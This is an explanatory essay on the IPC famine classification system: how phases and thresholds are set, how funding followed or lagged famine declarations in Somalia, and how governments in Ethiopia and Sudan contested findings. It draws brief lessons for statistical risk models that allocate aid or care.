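# When AI risk labels govern who gets resources: lessons from famine classification

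## How a hunger label is made and how it comes to move money

Aid agencies, insurers, hospitals and care services usually have less to give than people need, so they sort people and places into categories and help some categories before others. Hunger is a good place to start studying what happens when a classification decides who gets help, because most of the field uses the same one and its rules are public. This international system, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), sorts areas and people into five phases of acute food insecurity, from Phase 1 (minimal) to Phase 5 (catastrophe or famine). Acute food insecurity is a lack of food, at a particular time, that threatens lives or livelihoods.

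In 2025, about 266 million people were in that position, 22.9 percent of the population that analysts covered, according to PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026). Humanitarian funding for food crises fell that same year. Governments and agencies rely on the IPC to allocate much of this money. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, a statistical study of nearly 10,000 IPC assessments, estimates that, as of 2023, they used it to help allocate more than six billion dollars in food aid a year. Funding in 2023 fell between 33 and 53 percent short of estimated need.

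### Five phases and a 20 percent rule

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) built the IPC in Somalia in 2004 so that agencies with different surveys and vocabularies could describe hunger in the same terms. More than 30 countries now use it, and West Africa and the Sahel use a closely related system, the Cadre Harmonisé.

The phases apply first to households. A household in Phase 1 meets its food and other needs without doing anything unusual or unsustainable. In Phase 2, Stressed, it eats just enough but cannot pay for some other essentials. In Phase 3, Crisis, it either goes short of food or meets its food needs only through measures such as selling things it needs to earn a living. In Phase 4, Emergency, it is far short of food or avoids this only by desperate measures such as selling its land. In Phase 5, Catastrophe, it has an extreme lack of food even after trying every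 way to cope.

The IPC calls for urgent action in Phase 3 (Crisis) and above to close food gaps and save lives or livelihoods. In Phase 2 (Stressed), it recommends protecting livelihoods and reducing disaster risk. The line between these two phases therefore matters a great deal to a donor with a small emergency budget.

The IPC classifies areas by a separate rule. Under the 2021 edition of its technical manual, an area gets the most severe phase that at least 20 percent of its people have reached or passed. Suppose 12 percent of a district's people are in Phase 3, 6 percent in Phase 4 and 2 percent in Phase 5. That totals 20 percent, so the district is in Phase 3, although 8 percent of its people are in a worse phase.

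### How analysts agree on a phase

Each country has a technical working group of analysts from government, UN agencies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The government hosts the group where feasible. The group meets two to four times a year and collects no data of its own. Members bring household surveys, food prices, rainfall estimates, reports of fighting and any other available evidence, grade each item for reliability, and debate what to conclude.

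Analysts have to argue over the phase because the indicators disagree. Surveyors may ask what a household ate last week, how often it skipped meals, or whether it sold its tools, and each measure has its own cut-offs for the phases. In a 2008 manual, FAO described such thresholds as "an objective means for distinguishing phases". The IPC now uses them to guide analysts rather than to settle the answer. Its manual gives the example of Tete, Mozambique, in 2016, where 44 percent of households had a poor food consumption score, which on its own points to Phase 4 or 5. But the analysts knew that 13 percent had poor scores after the harvest even in a normal year, and that people there live largely on cereals and vegetables in the lean season. Fewer than 10 percent of households had turned to emergency ways of coping, and the analysts put the area in Phase 3.

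The reasoning is sensible, but it put the area one phase lower than the food score alone would have, and another group might have weighed the same figures differently.

Each group's members meet in private and aim for consensus. An organisation that still disagrees can record its minority view, and a dispute over Phase 4 can go to outside reviewers. Some donors suspect the groups of inflating their numbers to attract money, though *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* found signs that the numbers are too low.

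Where the evidence falls below a minimum standard, the group colours the area grey on its map. Grey means that evidence is missing, outdated or withheld, and people in the area may still be starving. Where the evidence is just above the minimum, the group may give the area a phase but may not publish a table of how many people are in each phase.

A current classification describes conditions at the time of the analysis, and a projection describes the most likely conditions in a stated later period. The current classification includes the effect of food that people have already received, so a district may be in Phase 2 only because food aid keeps arriving. The projection includes aid that agencies have planned and will probably be able to fund and deliver, but not aid they have only requested. The number of people in Phase 3 or above is therefore the number who need help beyond what is already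 on its way, and the IPC warns against reading it as the total number in need.

### Famine, and who confirms it

*The integrated food security phase classification system* (2026) points out that most IPC work concerns situations other than famine, although famine gets the most news coverage. Only two of the more than 10,000 assessments between 2017 and 2023 found famine. In 2025 alone there were two such findings, in parts of Gaza and Sudan.

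The IPC (2024) classifies an area as in famine when it passes three thresholds together:

- at least 20 percent of households have an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a district of 100,000 people, the threshold for deaths is 20 a day, or about 600 a month. Deaths from violence do not count towards it. Malnutrition normally means low weight for height, though analysts who lack those measurements may sometimes use arm circumference, with a different threshold.

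War and flooding keep surveyors out of many of the places where famine is most likely, so the IPC accepts two levels of evidence. "Famine with solid evidence" requires clear and compelling evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths. "Famine with reasonable evidence" requires clear evidence that an area has passed two of the three thresholds, and a reasonable judgement from the wider evidence that it has probably passed the third. Until 2022 this weaker level was called "Famine Likely", which could mislead people who read only the headlines, because it sounds like a forecast but described a famine that analysts believed was already under way.

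A "risk of famine" is a worst case that has a realistic chance of happening but is not the most likely outcome. The IPC issues it as a warning, without a phase or population figures. For example, IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026), a November update on displaced people around the town of Baidoa, reports that the risk of famine found among them in an earlier analysis was receding.

When a working group concludes that an area is in famine, the Famine Review Committee reviews the finding before it is published. The committee, a panel of independent experts on food, nutrition and mortality, dates from 2014 and has up to seven members, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza*. A review can also begin when a working group cannot agree about famine, when the IPC's central support unit has concerns, or when an IPC partner organisation requests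 one. The committee examines the evidence, decides whether a famine classification is plausible, and publishes its report. Declaring famine is left to governments and international agencies, and the IPC warns that by the time they do so, many people will already have died.

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US-funded forecaster of hunger crises founded in 1985, works alongside this process. It publishes a map of current conditions and two projections that together cover eight months. FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* describes its analysis as "IPC-compatible", meaning that it uses the same phases and the main IPC protocols but does not wait for a working group to agree. This makes it faster and more independent, but it also means that one district can have two different phases at once. FEWS NET (2024) commits, however, not to declare famine (Phase 5) without the committee's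 review.

### From evidence to help

A phase is officially only a description. The IPC calls the decisions that follow "a separate and distinct process", in which planners also have to consider what they can pay for and deliver. In practice, people use the phase directly in those decisions. Under the guidance in the Food Security Cluster's *Integrated Phase Classification*, the official who coordinates food aid organisations in a country must make sure needs overviews and response plans properly reflect the IPC results. Funding appeals cite the same figures.

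Evidence produces a score, and comparing the score with a threshold determines the label. The label is the category an area or person is placed in, such as "crisis". An allocation rule, written or customary, then determines what that category entitles them to, and the last step is the help they receive.

The same chain applies to a risk model, which is a statistical or machine learning system that estimates how likely or severe a harm is for a person or place.

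| Link | Hunger classification | Risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Surveys, prices, rainfall, deaths | Past records, survey answers, satellite images |
| Score | Share of people in Phase 3 or above | Estimated chance or size of a harm |
| Threshold | 20 percent | A cut-off that the model's owner chooses |
| Label | "Crisis" | "High risk" |
| Allocation rule | Fund areas in Phase 3 or above | Offer extra care, or pay out on a policy |
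| Help received | Food or cash that reaches households | Care or money that reaches the person |

Working groups and risk models differ mainly in how they turn evidence into a score. A working group weighs its evidence through debate. A developer fits a risk model to past cases and must choose a target variable, the quantity the model predicts. This may differ from the need that matters. For example, a developer who wants to predict hunger may have good records only of food prices. An analyst in a working group can also point out that people in Tete always eat a lot of cereal, but a model can take this into account only if someone has put it in the data. Some schemes also remove human discretion over payment by using a trigger, a threshold that releases money automatically once a measurement crosses it.

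Suppose two districts have 100,000 people each, with 19 percent in Phase 3 or above in the first and 20 percent in the second. The 20 percent rule puts the first district in Phase 2 and the second in Phase 3. If donors fund only Phase 3 areas, the 19,000 people in Phase 3 or above in the first district get no help, although the second district has only 1,000 more such people.

A survey can easily miss a difference that small. The IPC rates a simple survey of as few as 150 households as good method. If one finds that 20 percent are in crisis, and the sample is random, the 95 percent margin of error is

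1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 150) ≈ 0.064

or about 6.4 percentage points either way. The true share could plausibly be 14 percent, or 26. Working groups look at more than one source, which helps, but they still have to come down on one side of the line.

A threshold makes some sense because it lets donors compare districts in different countries, and because opening an aid operation is expensive however few people it serves. But the sharp drop in help below 20 percent comes from the allocation rule. A donor who paid per hungry person would give the two districts almost the same amount, in a ratio of 19 to 20. Donors could do this in most places by using the working groups' population tables, but not where the evidence is too weak for a table and only the phase is available.

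### Explicit and covert rationing

Leaving the 19,000 without help is rationing, a term long debated in health policy. *Hospital and health care rationing* (HOPE, 2000) defines it as denying, for reasons other than clinical judgement, treatment that would do the patient some good. Withholding a useless drug is therefore not rationing, and neither is sending food elsewhere when a district is well fed. The 19,000 would benefit from help but are denied it for financial reasons.

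In explicit rationing, those in charge acknowledge a shortage and limit help by a declared rule that determines who is left out. A standard example is Oregon's public health plan, which defined the package of treatments it would cover. Explicit rationing is usually contrasted with implicit rationing. Mechanic (1995), in *Dilemmas in rationing health care services*, described how doctors ration implicitly when they work within fixed budgets, and defended the practice against critics who thought it unfair and inefficient. Implicit rationing need not deceive anyone, since doctor and patient may both know that money is tight.

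Covert rationing is worse because it presents a limit set by lack of resources as a finding about need. It is easy to do without intending to. In *Thinking about rationing*, Klein counts denying a treatment as a form of rationing, whether the reason is that it is ineffective, that it is expensive, or some combination of the two. A patient who hears only that the treatment does not work well cannot tell that cost was also a reason.

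Asking whether a label would change if the budget doubled helps to separate honest labels from those influenced by a shortage of money. If donors double their money and extend aid to the district at 19 percent, which stays in Phase 2, they have changed the allocation rule but not the label. They had refused aid earlier for lack of money, and that reason was explicit if they had said so. But if the working group goes back to the same surveys once the money doubles and finds 20 percent, the shortage of money had influenced the label.

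This experiment is usually impossible to run, so the evidence has to come from how labels changed when budgets rose or fell. Projections need particular care because they include aid that is likely to arrive. More money can properly move a district from Phase 3 to Phase 2 in a projection, since more people will eat. The direction of the change distinguishes an honest projection from covert rationing, in which officials find more need when there is more money. FEWS NET makes the comparison easier by marking the areas that would probably be at least one phase worse without aid.

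Money also pays for surveys, so a bigger budget might turn a grey area into a Phase 4 area just because someone surveyed it. The test therefore has to compare labels based on the same evidence, and it cannot rule out a problem in a district left unlabeled because nobody could afford to visit it.

A risk model can fail the test without anyone intending it. Suppose a care programme has 500 places, and its managers label the 500 people with the highest scores "high risk". The next year they have 1,000 places, so they label 1,000 people, and an extra 500 become "high risk" with no change in their health. If the managers had used the same ranking but called the list "people we have room for", they would have been rationing openly.

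## Somalia in 2011 and 2022: funding before and after a famine declaration

Donors gave most of the money for Somalia in 2011 only after the United Nations declared famine, although analysts had been issuing warnings for eleven months and the IPC calls for urgent action from Phase 3. In 2022 donors gave heavily after a warning, and no declaration followed. Comparing the two years gives some idea of how much a famine declaration adds to what donors already know, and how many people die while donors wait for one.

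### Eleven months of warnings

FAO's Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU) and FEWS NET jointly tracked hunger in Somalia. *2011 famine in South Somalia* lists the alerts they issued. Its authors, Nur, Busili and colleagues, worked for FSNAU and had a reason to show that it had done its job, but the alerts are public and dated, so the list can be checked.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | FSNAU warns that poor rains could easily undo the gains of a good season. FEWS NET warns that La Niña, a Pacific weather pattern, may cut the next harvest. |
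| 2 November 2010 | FEWS NET advises that supporting livelihoods early could soften the effects. |
| 26 January 2011 | FSNAU reports crop failure and a severe shortage of water. |
| 21 March 2011 | Both warn that extreme food insecurity is likely because of drought and a lack of aid. |
| 20 June 2011 | FSNAU reports record food prices after two poor rainy seasons. |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in Lower Shabelle and part of Bakool. |
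| 3 August 2011 | The UN adds part of Middle Shabelle and the displaced people in Mogadishu and Afgooye. |
| 5 September 2011 | FSNAU and FEWS NET report famine in Bay. |
| 3 February 2012 | The UN declares the famine over. |

Donors gave little in response to the early alerts. In *Managing Famine Risk*, a study for the British policy institute Chatham House, Bailey (2013) found that both the amount sought in the UN's appeal for Somalia and the amount donors gave to it stayed almost flat until July 2011. The day after the famine declaration, a late-2010 appeal for $535 million was still more than $250 million short, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. declares famine in southern Somalia* (2011).

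Funding rose sharply after the 2011 declaration. In *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?*, a 2023 brief from the Feinstein International Center, Maxwell, Day and Hailey added up what donors paid or committed. The total was $93.5 million from March to June 2011, or about $23 million a month, and $1.03 billion from July to October, or about $257 million a month, eleven times the earlier rate. In an earlier article for the Emergency Nutrition Network, *Evidence, Analysis, and the Politics of Declaring Famine*, Maxwell and Hailey wrote that funding for the appeal doubled within days although "everyone already knew that Somalia was facing a severe crisis".

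### Deaths before the declaration

The UN issued no death toll during the famine. Afterwards FAO and FEWS NET commissioned an estimate from two universities. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, started from 205 surveys in which interviewers had asked households about deaths in the previous three months. Where a place had no survey for a given month, they predicted its death rate from wages and grain prices, fighting, epidemics and the presence of aid. They then calculated excess deaths as

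(estimated death rate − death rate expected without the emergency) × population × time

Checchi and Robinson's best estimate was 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, or 4.6 percent of the population. About half were children under five. The estimate depends heavily on the death rate expected without the crisis, which nobody can observe. Under two other ways of setting that rate, which they trusted less, the toll could be as low as 143,000.

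Excess deaths began in October 2010, passed 20,000 a month in May 2011 and peaked at about 30,000 a month, according to FEWS NET (2013). The Week's *How famine killed 133,000 kids in Somalia* reports that 120,000 people, nearly half of the total, had died by the time famine was declared on 20 July. This is plausible given the monthly estimates, since 20,000 deaths a month from the start of May would add up to more than 50,000 by the declaration, on top of seven months of earlier excess deaths. But surveyors covered little of the period before May, so the estimated share who died before the declaration comes mainly from the statistical model.

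Philippe Lazzarini, then the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, told UN News (2013) that the findings confirmed "that we could have done more before famine was declared". Checchi and Robinson observed that large amounts of aid arrived only once death rates and other indicators had reached Phase 5 levels. The evidence was good and the warnings were right, but the allocation rule failed. In practice, donors had raised the threshold for a large response from Phase 3 to Phase 5 without anyone announcing it.

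### Why donors waited

Al Shabaab, an armed Islamist group that the United States lists as a terrorist organization, controlled much of the south and was at war with the government Western donors supported. Bailey writes that under US law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their supplies ended up with al Shabaab. Aid fell by half between 2008 and 2011. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, left the south in January 2010, after repeated attacks on its staff and shortly before UN investigators alleged that large amounts of its food had been diverted. Al Shabaab then banned it from returning and later expelled 16 more agencies and NGOs.

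The restrictions also make it harder to tell how much of the jump in funding was due to the famine declaration. After months of negotiation, the US government agreed to a licence that let aid groups work around the restrictions, at about the same time as the declaration. The Feinstein brief treats the timing as partly coincidence, so some of the billion dollars might have come that summer without a famine label. Some analysts also doubt that earlier money could have prevented the famine, since so few agencies could reach the people who were starving.

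Bailey's other reasons would apply to almost any forecast. Officials who release money for a crisis that never happens have made a traceable mistake with taxpayers' money. Waiting for certainty carries little risk for them, and they may hope that another donor will pay first. Even if early aid works, they have trouble proving it, because a crisis that aid prevented looks much like one that forecasters exaggerated.

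A small calculation shows how far this can delay a decision. Let *p* be the probability of famine, *W* the blame for wasting money if no famine comes, and *L* the blame for being late if one does. An official who cares only about blame will act when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If officials are blamed four times as much for wasting money as for acting late, they wait until famine is more than 80 percent likely. A declaration pushes the probability of famine, *p*, close to 1. It also brings television crews, which increases the blame for acting late, *L*. Funding can therefore rise after a declaration even when donors learn almost nothing new from it.

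Many aid workers were also so used to Somalia's long crisis that they doubted 2011 would be much worse than an ordinary dry year. One told Chatham House, "We knew a famine was coming, we just didn't know when."

### Money on a warning in 2022

Donors moved faster in the next two crises. In January 2017, analysts projected famine in Somalia. Funding nearly tripled over the following months, and no famine occurred. In April 2022, during another drought, analysts warned of a risk of famine in southern and central Somalia, and funding tripled. Most of the increase came from the US aid agency, USAID. FEWS NET had been sending it internal messages about the drought since late 2021.

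In August 2022, analysts projected famine as the most likely outcome in Baidoa and Burhakaba, two districts in the Bay region, and they projected famine again in November. The IPC never classified either district as being in famine. Meanwhile, aid officials and journalists called for a declaration, arguing it would bring in more money.

Maxwell, Day and Hailey wrote their brief to test that belief. They compared funding before and after 16 IPC findings and warnings in six countries between 2011 and 2022. These are six of them:

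| Place and date | Finding | Previous four months | Four months from the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, July 2011 | Famine | $94 million | $1,028 million |
| Somalia, January 2017 | Famine projected | $202 million | $570 million |
| South Sudan, February 2017 | Famine | $343 million | $495 million |
| South Sudan, December 2020 | Famine likely | $249 million | $197 million |
| Somalia, April 2022 | Risk of famine | $366 million | $1,107 million |
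| Somalia, August 2022 | Famine projected | $1,107 million | $431 million |

Funding rose after seven of the 16 and fell after the other nine. No other increase came close to the elevenfold rise of July 2011, which seems to have shaped what many aid workers expect of a declaration. The comparison is rough because donors fix most of their budgets long in advance, and country totals do not show how much reached the hungriest districts. Funding fell after August 2022 mostly because donors had already given so much that spring. Still, the figures do not support the idea that only a declaration brings money.

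In 2023, researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and Imperial College London estimated that Somalia still had about 43,000 excess deaths in 2022, around half of them children under five. That is about 3,600 a month, compared with an average of 13,600 a month in southern and central Somalia during the 2010–2012 emergency.

Aid may have averted a famine in 2022. The timing fits, and the Feinstein brief credits the extra funds with only part of the result. Checchi and Robinson's earlier mortality study gives some independent support. In the Somali surveys, death rates were especially high where a day's wage bought little grain and aid was also absent, and the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. This is a correlation, and it could partly reflect agencies' tendency to avoid the most violent places, but the study's model accounted for fighting.

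The other reading is that mass death took place without meeting the famine threshold. The threshold is a daily death rate within one area, so a country can lose a great many people without any area crossing it. If a population of a million had a death rate of 1.9 per 10,000 a day, it would be just under the famine threshold of 2. With a normal rate of 0.7, the excess would be 1.2 per 10,000, or 120 deaths a day. Over a year, that would amount to 43,800 excess deaths, slightly more than the estimate for the whole of Somalia, without the death rate reaching the famine threshold.

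Aid probably helped to keep the worst districts below the famine threshold in 2022, but tens of thousands of people still died. The lack of a famine declaration did not mean that Somalia had escaped disaster. Nor can the national death toll show whether Baidoa or Burhakaba crossed the threshold for a few weeks.

### Do the thresholds come too late?

*Rethinking current famine classification*, a Lancet paper by De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey, argues that the IPC should stop relying on death rates to identify famine, partly because they rise late. In the western Netherlands under German occupation, food rations fell below 1,500 kilocalories a day in late 1944, but deaths began to rise only three months later. A response that waited for the death rate to rise would have come too late to prevent the first deaths.

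The same thing happened in Bay in 2011. Surveys that July found acute malnutrition far above the 30 percent threshold, but only 1.1 deaths per 10,000 people a day among households that lived from both crops and livestock. In August the rate was 2.17, and analysts reported famine on 5 September. The survey method adds to the delay because a death rate averaged over the previous three months is lower than the current rate while deaths are rising.

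De Zwarte and colleagues also object that the IPC designed its thresholds for rural Africa. In Gaza before October 2023, fewer than 0.1 people per 10,000 died each day, so deaths would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the threshold. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, they say, a sixfold or sevenfold rise would be enough. The gap may be wider, because Checchi and Robinson put the normal death rate in southern and central Somalia at 0.5 to 0.8, so deaths there would have to rise only two-and-a-half to fourfold.

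The Dutch famine of 1944–45, known as the Hunger Winter, is their main historical example. In March 1945 about 3.4 of every 10,000 infants in the big cities died each day, four times the pre-war rate. Among children aged one to four the rate was 0.5, a sevenfold rise. The IPC's threshold for children under five is 4. If there were about as many children at each year of age, the combined rate for under-fives was roughly

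(3.4 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 ≈ 1.1

or little more than a quarter of the threshold, in one of the best-known famines in modern European history.

The paper suggests birth weight as an earlier sign. Babies whose mothers spent the last three months of pregnancy in the Hunger Winter weighed about 300 grams less than babies born before it. Birth weight would be useful wherever clinics weigh newborns, but weighing them would have been difficult in southern Somalia in 2011.

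The argument about delay is stronger than the argument about relative increases, because a fixed death rate at least counts each death equally. If the IPC called any fourfold rise in deaths a famine, a population with a normal death rate of 0.1 would qualify at 0.4, while southern Somalis, whose normal rate is 0.7, would have to reach 2.8. Seven times as large a share of Somalis would have to die to get the same label, because more of them die in ordinary years. De Zwarte and colleagues do not propose this rule, but any measure based on relative increases tends to require more deaths where the normal rate is higher.

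Some of the disagreement is about what the word "famine" covers. According to the Feinstein International Center's *New insights for understanding when famines begin and end*, Howe's *When do famines begin and end?* (2026) distinguishes famine risk, famine processes, famines and famine legacies. By these definitions, southern Somalia was presumably already in a famine process in October 2010, when excess deaths began. Donors who fund only famines provide no money in those months, when the most harm can still be prevented.

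### The case for a high bar

People who run the classification have practical reasons for keeping it strict. In Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives*, Luca Russo, FAO's lead analyst on food crises and chair of the IPC's steering committee, said that after a false declaration "people will not listen next time". Vanessa Roy of FEWS NET added that calling a crisis a famine draws resources to it from other places. The article also quotes a call for new criteria that analysts could apply within hours, since in a war zone they may not have weeks.

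Russo and Roy's worry had some basis. In early 2012, with the failure in Somalia still fresh in memory, attention turned to a poor harvest in the Sahel. FEWS NET expected at most Phase 3 there, which was not unusual for the lean season, while parts of the Horn of Africa were in Phase 4. Bailey found that the European Commission and at least two large NGOs nevertheless raised the possibility of famine in the Sahel. Some aid workers complained that the Horn, where need was arguably greater, had been forgotten.

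Maxwell, Day and Hailey also oppose a lower bar. If agencies could declare famine more easily, they argue, every emergency would become a "famine-prevention emergency", and donors would find it harder to pick out the worst. They would prefer donors to act on projections. This seems right, and it answers much of the complaint about delay. Defining famine by a death rate that lags by three months does little harm unless funding depends on the definition, in which case it does a great deal. The IPC can keep a strict test for famine while donors release money well before a declaration.

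### Baidoa in 2026

Donors who act on projections will pay for some famines that never come. In September 2026 the IPC projected that nearly 26,000 displaced people in Baidoa would be in Phase 5 between October and December. It also warned of a risk of famine among the town's displaced people if El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that can bring heavy rain to East Africa, caused severe floods and drove more people from their homes. By November those floods had not come, and the IPC dropped the warning. The displaced population was still in Phase 4. The national projection fell only slightly, from 5.4 million people in Phase 3 or above to 5.3 million.

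It would be a mistake to call this a false alarm, or a success. The IPC had said what might happen if there were severe floods, and there were none. What the absence of a famine says about a warning depends on two other facts:

| Did the feared shock happen? | Did extra aid arrive in time? | What the absence of famine suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Very little, because nothing tested the warning |
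| Yes | No | The warning was probably too pessimistic |
| Yes | Yes | Aid worked, or the warning was too pessimistic |

Somalia in 2017 belongs in the last row, which is the hard one to assess. The Feinstein International Center's *Understanding famine trajectories could transform prevention efforts* reports that researchers who compared four crises in Somalia and South Sudan classed it as an "arrested deterioration", meaning that conditions worsened but stopped short of famine. Analysts can test whether aid stopped the decline by checking whether malnutrition and deaths levelled off where and when food or cash arrived, and kept climbing in places with the same drought but less help.

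A single warning rarely shows whether forecasters exaggerate. The IPC defines a risk of famine as an outcome that is not the most likely one, so most of these warnings should not be followed by famine. If each had a one in four chance of coming true, ten warnings would lead to two or three famines on average, even without aid. A donor who counted the other seven or eight as false alarms would stop listening to forecasters whose estimates were accurate. The forecasters' record is hard to check because the definition gives no percentage. But the September warning specified the floods it depended on, so by November anyone could see why the risk had receded.

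## Ethiopia and Sudan: governments that rejected or blocked famine findings

FSNAU, the unit that tracked hunger in Somalia in 2011, worked from Nairobi, independently of any Somali government. In most other countries, a government official heads the technical working group. That is awkward in a civil war, because the government may be fighting over the area the group has to classify. Ethiopia's government rejected an IPC analysis of its Tigray region in 2021, and Sudan's government tried to prevent a famine finding in 2024. The IPC published its findings both times, but Ethiopia then barred it from the country, and analysts now classify much of Sudan from old or indirect evidence.

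### What a government brings

Governments usually direct the process out of respect for state sovereignty, according to MSF-CRASH, a research centre of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). Analysts also depend on governments, which help to run the monitoring sites where health workers measure children and must give surveyors permission to travel. Government agreement also makes a finding easier to act on. In *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It's failing* (Masri, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), Nicholas Haan, who thought of the classification while working in Somalia, told Reuters that Somalis were readier to accept hard decisions about where aid went because they had helped to gather the evidence.

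*Analysing Famine* (Maxwell and Hailey, 2021) compared six countries and drew on 339 interviews. Almost all interviewees agreed that governments should lead, and some thought anything less would be neo-colonial. But Maxwell and Hailey saw a clear conflict of interest where a government is at war. In South Sudan, government-led groups had suppressed or reversed whole analyses.

Refusing permission for a survey is less conspicuous than suppressing a report. Analysts can say little about famine without data on deaths, so an authority that wants to avoid the subject can prevent anyone from collecting them. The IPC's weaker level of evidence limits this power because it requires clear evidence on only two of the three famine thresholds. But an authority that keeps surveyors out altogether also blocks the malnutrition figures. When officials cite insecurity as the reason, outsiders often cannot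 tell whether that is the real reason.

Some analysts also censor themselves. Maxwell and Hailey found dozens of South Sudanese cases in which the share of people rose with each phase up to Phase 4 and then dropped to zero in Phase 5. Nearly half the districts that analysts checked for famine risk in Yemen in 2018 had the same pattern. This pattern could be genuine only if food aid were reaching exactly the hungriest people, which was not happening in South Sudan. It suited everyone involved in the analysis because Phase 4 keeps money coming without anyone having to mention famine.

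Jeremy Konyndyk, who heads the aid group Refugees International, told Reuters that the system "inadvertently gives a veto to any belligerent party". This overstates a government's power to stop publication, but governments do come close to having a veto over the evidence. Belligerents can also push for findings of more severe hunger. According to Reuters' sources, Houthi rebels in Yemen picked the people who collected survey data in 2023 and pressed the IPC to classify towns as emergencies. The Houthis deny this. An IPC team concluded that the data overstated hunger. The IPC did not publish the Houthi-led analysis, and it withheld its own for security reasons.

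### Tigray in 2021

War broke out in Tigray in November 2020 between Ethiopia's government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the region's former ruling party. The following May, 40 analysts, including federal and regional officials, met to classify Tigray and its neighbouring zones. Their results, published on 10 June in IPC's *5.5 million people in Tigray and neighbouring zones of Afar and Amhara* (2021), put 5.5 million people, or 61 percent of the population covered, in Phase 3 or above. Of these, 353,000 were in Phase 5, all in Tigray.

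News reports described this as famine. Paravicini and Nichols (2021), in *Some 350,000 people in Ethiopia's Tigray in famine*, wrote of people "in famine conditions", and the UN's aid chief, Mark Lowcock, said there was famine in Tigray, according to The Algemeiner's *About 350,000 People in Ethiopia's Tigray in Famine* (2021). But the IPC had not classified any area as in famine. It describes households in Phase 5 as in "catastrophe" and uses "famine" only for areas. Plaut (2025), in *Why the UN refused to declare a famine in Tigray*, asks why the IPC used one word for Tigray and the other for Gaza, and this distinction explains much of the difference. In the worst-hit parts of Tigray, 10 percent of people were in Phase 5, half the famine threshold for food.

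The result also depended on where the analysts drew their boundaries. One of the areas at 10 percent had 1.4 million people, 144,000 of them in Phase 5. If the analysts had split it into two areas of equal population, and all 144,000 had lived in one of them, that area would have reached 20 percent.

Ethiopian officials raised four objections, some of them before the report came out.

Mitiku Kassa, the head of the government's disaster committee, said that there was no food shortage and that aid had reached more than 90 percent of people. He also accused the TPLF of attacking aid convoys. The analysts had already accounted for aid that reached up to 5 million people in the preceding months, and the 353,000 were starving despite it. Receiving aid did not mean having enough to eat, because rations covered about two-thirds of a person's energy needs and many families shared theirs.

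Mitiku told the newspaper Capital Ethiopia that none of the criteria for famine had been met. He was right that nobody had shown an area to be in famine. But the analysts had no representative survey of malnutrition, so nobody could say with confidence that every area was below the thresholds. The analysts asked for proper surveys of both malnutrition and deaths.

A senior diplomat complained anonymously that the survey methods were poor, and the complaint was partly justified. The analysts relied mainly on telephone interviews and on newly displaced people's accounts of the places they had fled. A fasting period shortly before the interviews may have made diets look worse than usual. But the telephone interviews missed people without a working phone or signal, and the hardest places to reach were among the hungriest, which would have made hunger look less severe than it was. The IPC published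 these limitations with the results.

Government analysts took part in the meeting that reached the consensus, but their superiors then declined to endorse it. The government objected that the IPC had not consulted it properly, and a senior official later told Reuters that the government saw publication as "unilateral and unauthorized". That complaint is about who may publish a finding, not whether the finding is correct.

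The Famine Review Committee reported on 22 July. The war was too volatile for it to choose a most likely scenario, so it considered four and found a medium to high risk of famine in three, according to FSIN, a network that compiles data on food crises. Plaut quotes the committee as also writing that whether it classified a famine was "in many ways, besides the point". This was sensible advice to donors, since hundreds of thousands of people were starving either way, but it also left the government free to keep saying that nobody had found a famine.

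The finding had more effect on diplomacy than on aid deliveries. At a US and EU event on Tigray, the American ambassador to the UN warned against repeating the mistake of an earlier Ethiopian famine that killed more than a million people. But only about 321 trucks of supplies got through between mid-July and mid-August. FEWS NET's *Extreme outcomes persist in Tigray amid limited assistance* (2021) estimates that they carried no more than a tenth of the food the region needed that month.

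Ethiopia's government later expelled seven senior UN officials and blocked the IPC's access to the country. When Reuters published its investigation in December 2024, the IPC had not done another analysis there, though an official said talks had begun.

### Zamzam and Sudan's withdrawal

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023. In January 2024, staff from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) measured the upper arms of 659 randomly chosen children in Zamzam, a camp in North Darfur with about 500,000 people. Almost 25 percent were acutely malnourished, and the famine threshold for that measurement is 15 percent.

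The head of North Darfur's health ministry, Ibrahim Khatir, said that MSF had exaggerated to raise money. Aid agencies do sometimes gain from high numbers, as Maxwell and Hailey found, so the suspicion is a fair one to test. For a simple random sample the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 659) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points either way. Even if the true margin were twice as large, the rate would be above 18 percent. Chance cannot explain the result, and a later, larger screening by MSF found one child in three malnourished.

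Other officials objected to what a famine finding might lead to. Sudan's ambassador to the UN said it would increase pressure to open a border crossing from Chad, through which arms might reach the RSF. The agriculture minister raised similar concerns in a letter to Jose Lopez, who runs the IPC's global programme. Lopez replied that diversion of aid and the spread of the war were outside the purpose of a famine review. A government may have good military reasons to fear an open border, but they don't show how many children are starving.

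The IPC reported famine in Zamzam in August 2024, six months after MSF published its survey. A famine review normally takes two or three weeks, according to FEWS NET, so the review explains little of the delay. Reuters journalists counted new graves in satellite images of the camp's cemeteries and found at least 1.6 a day in March and at least 4 a day by November.

Soon after the finding, the government agreed to open the Adré crossing from Chad for three months. US-led talks were under way at the time, so the finding may not have been the only reason. Little aid reached Zamzam. At one point that autumn, MSF could not treat 5,000 malnourished children there because the warring parties were blocking its supplies.

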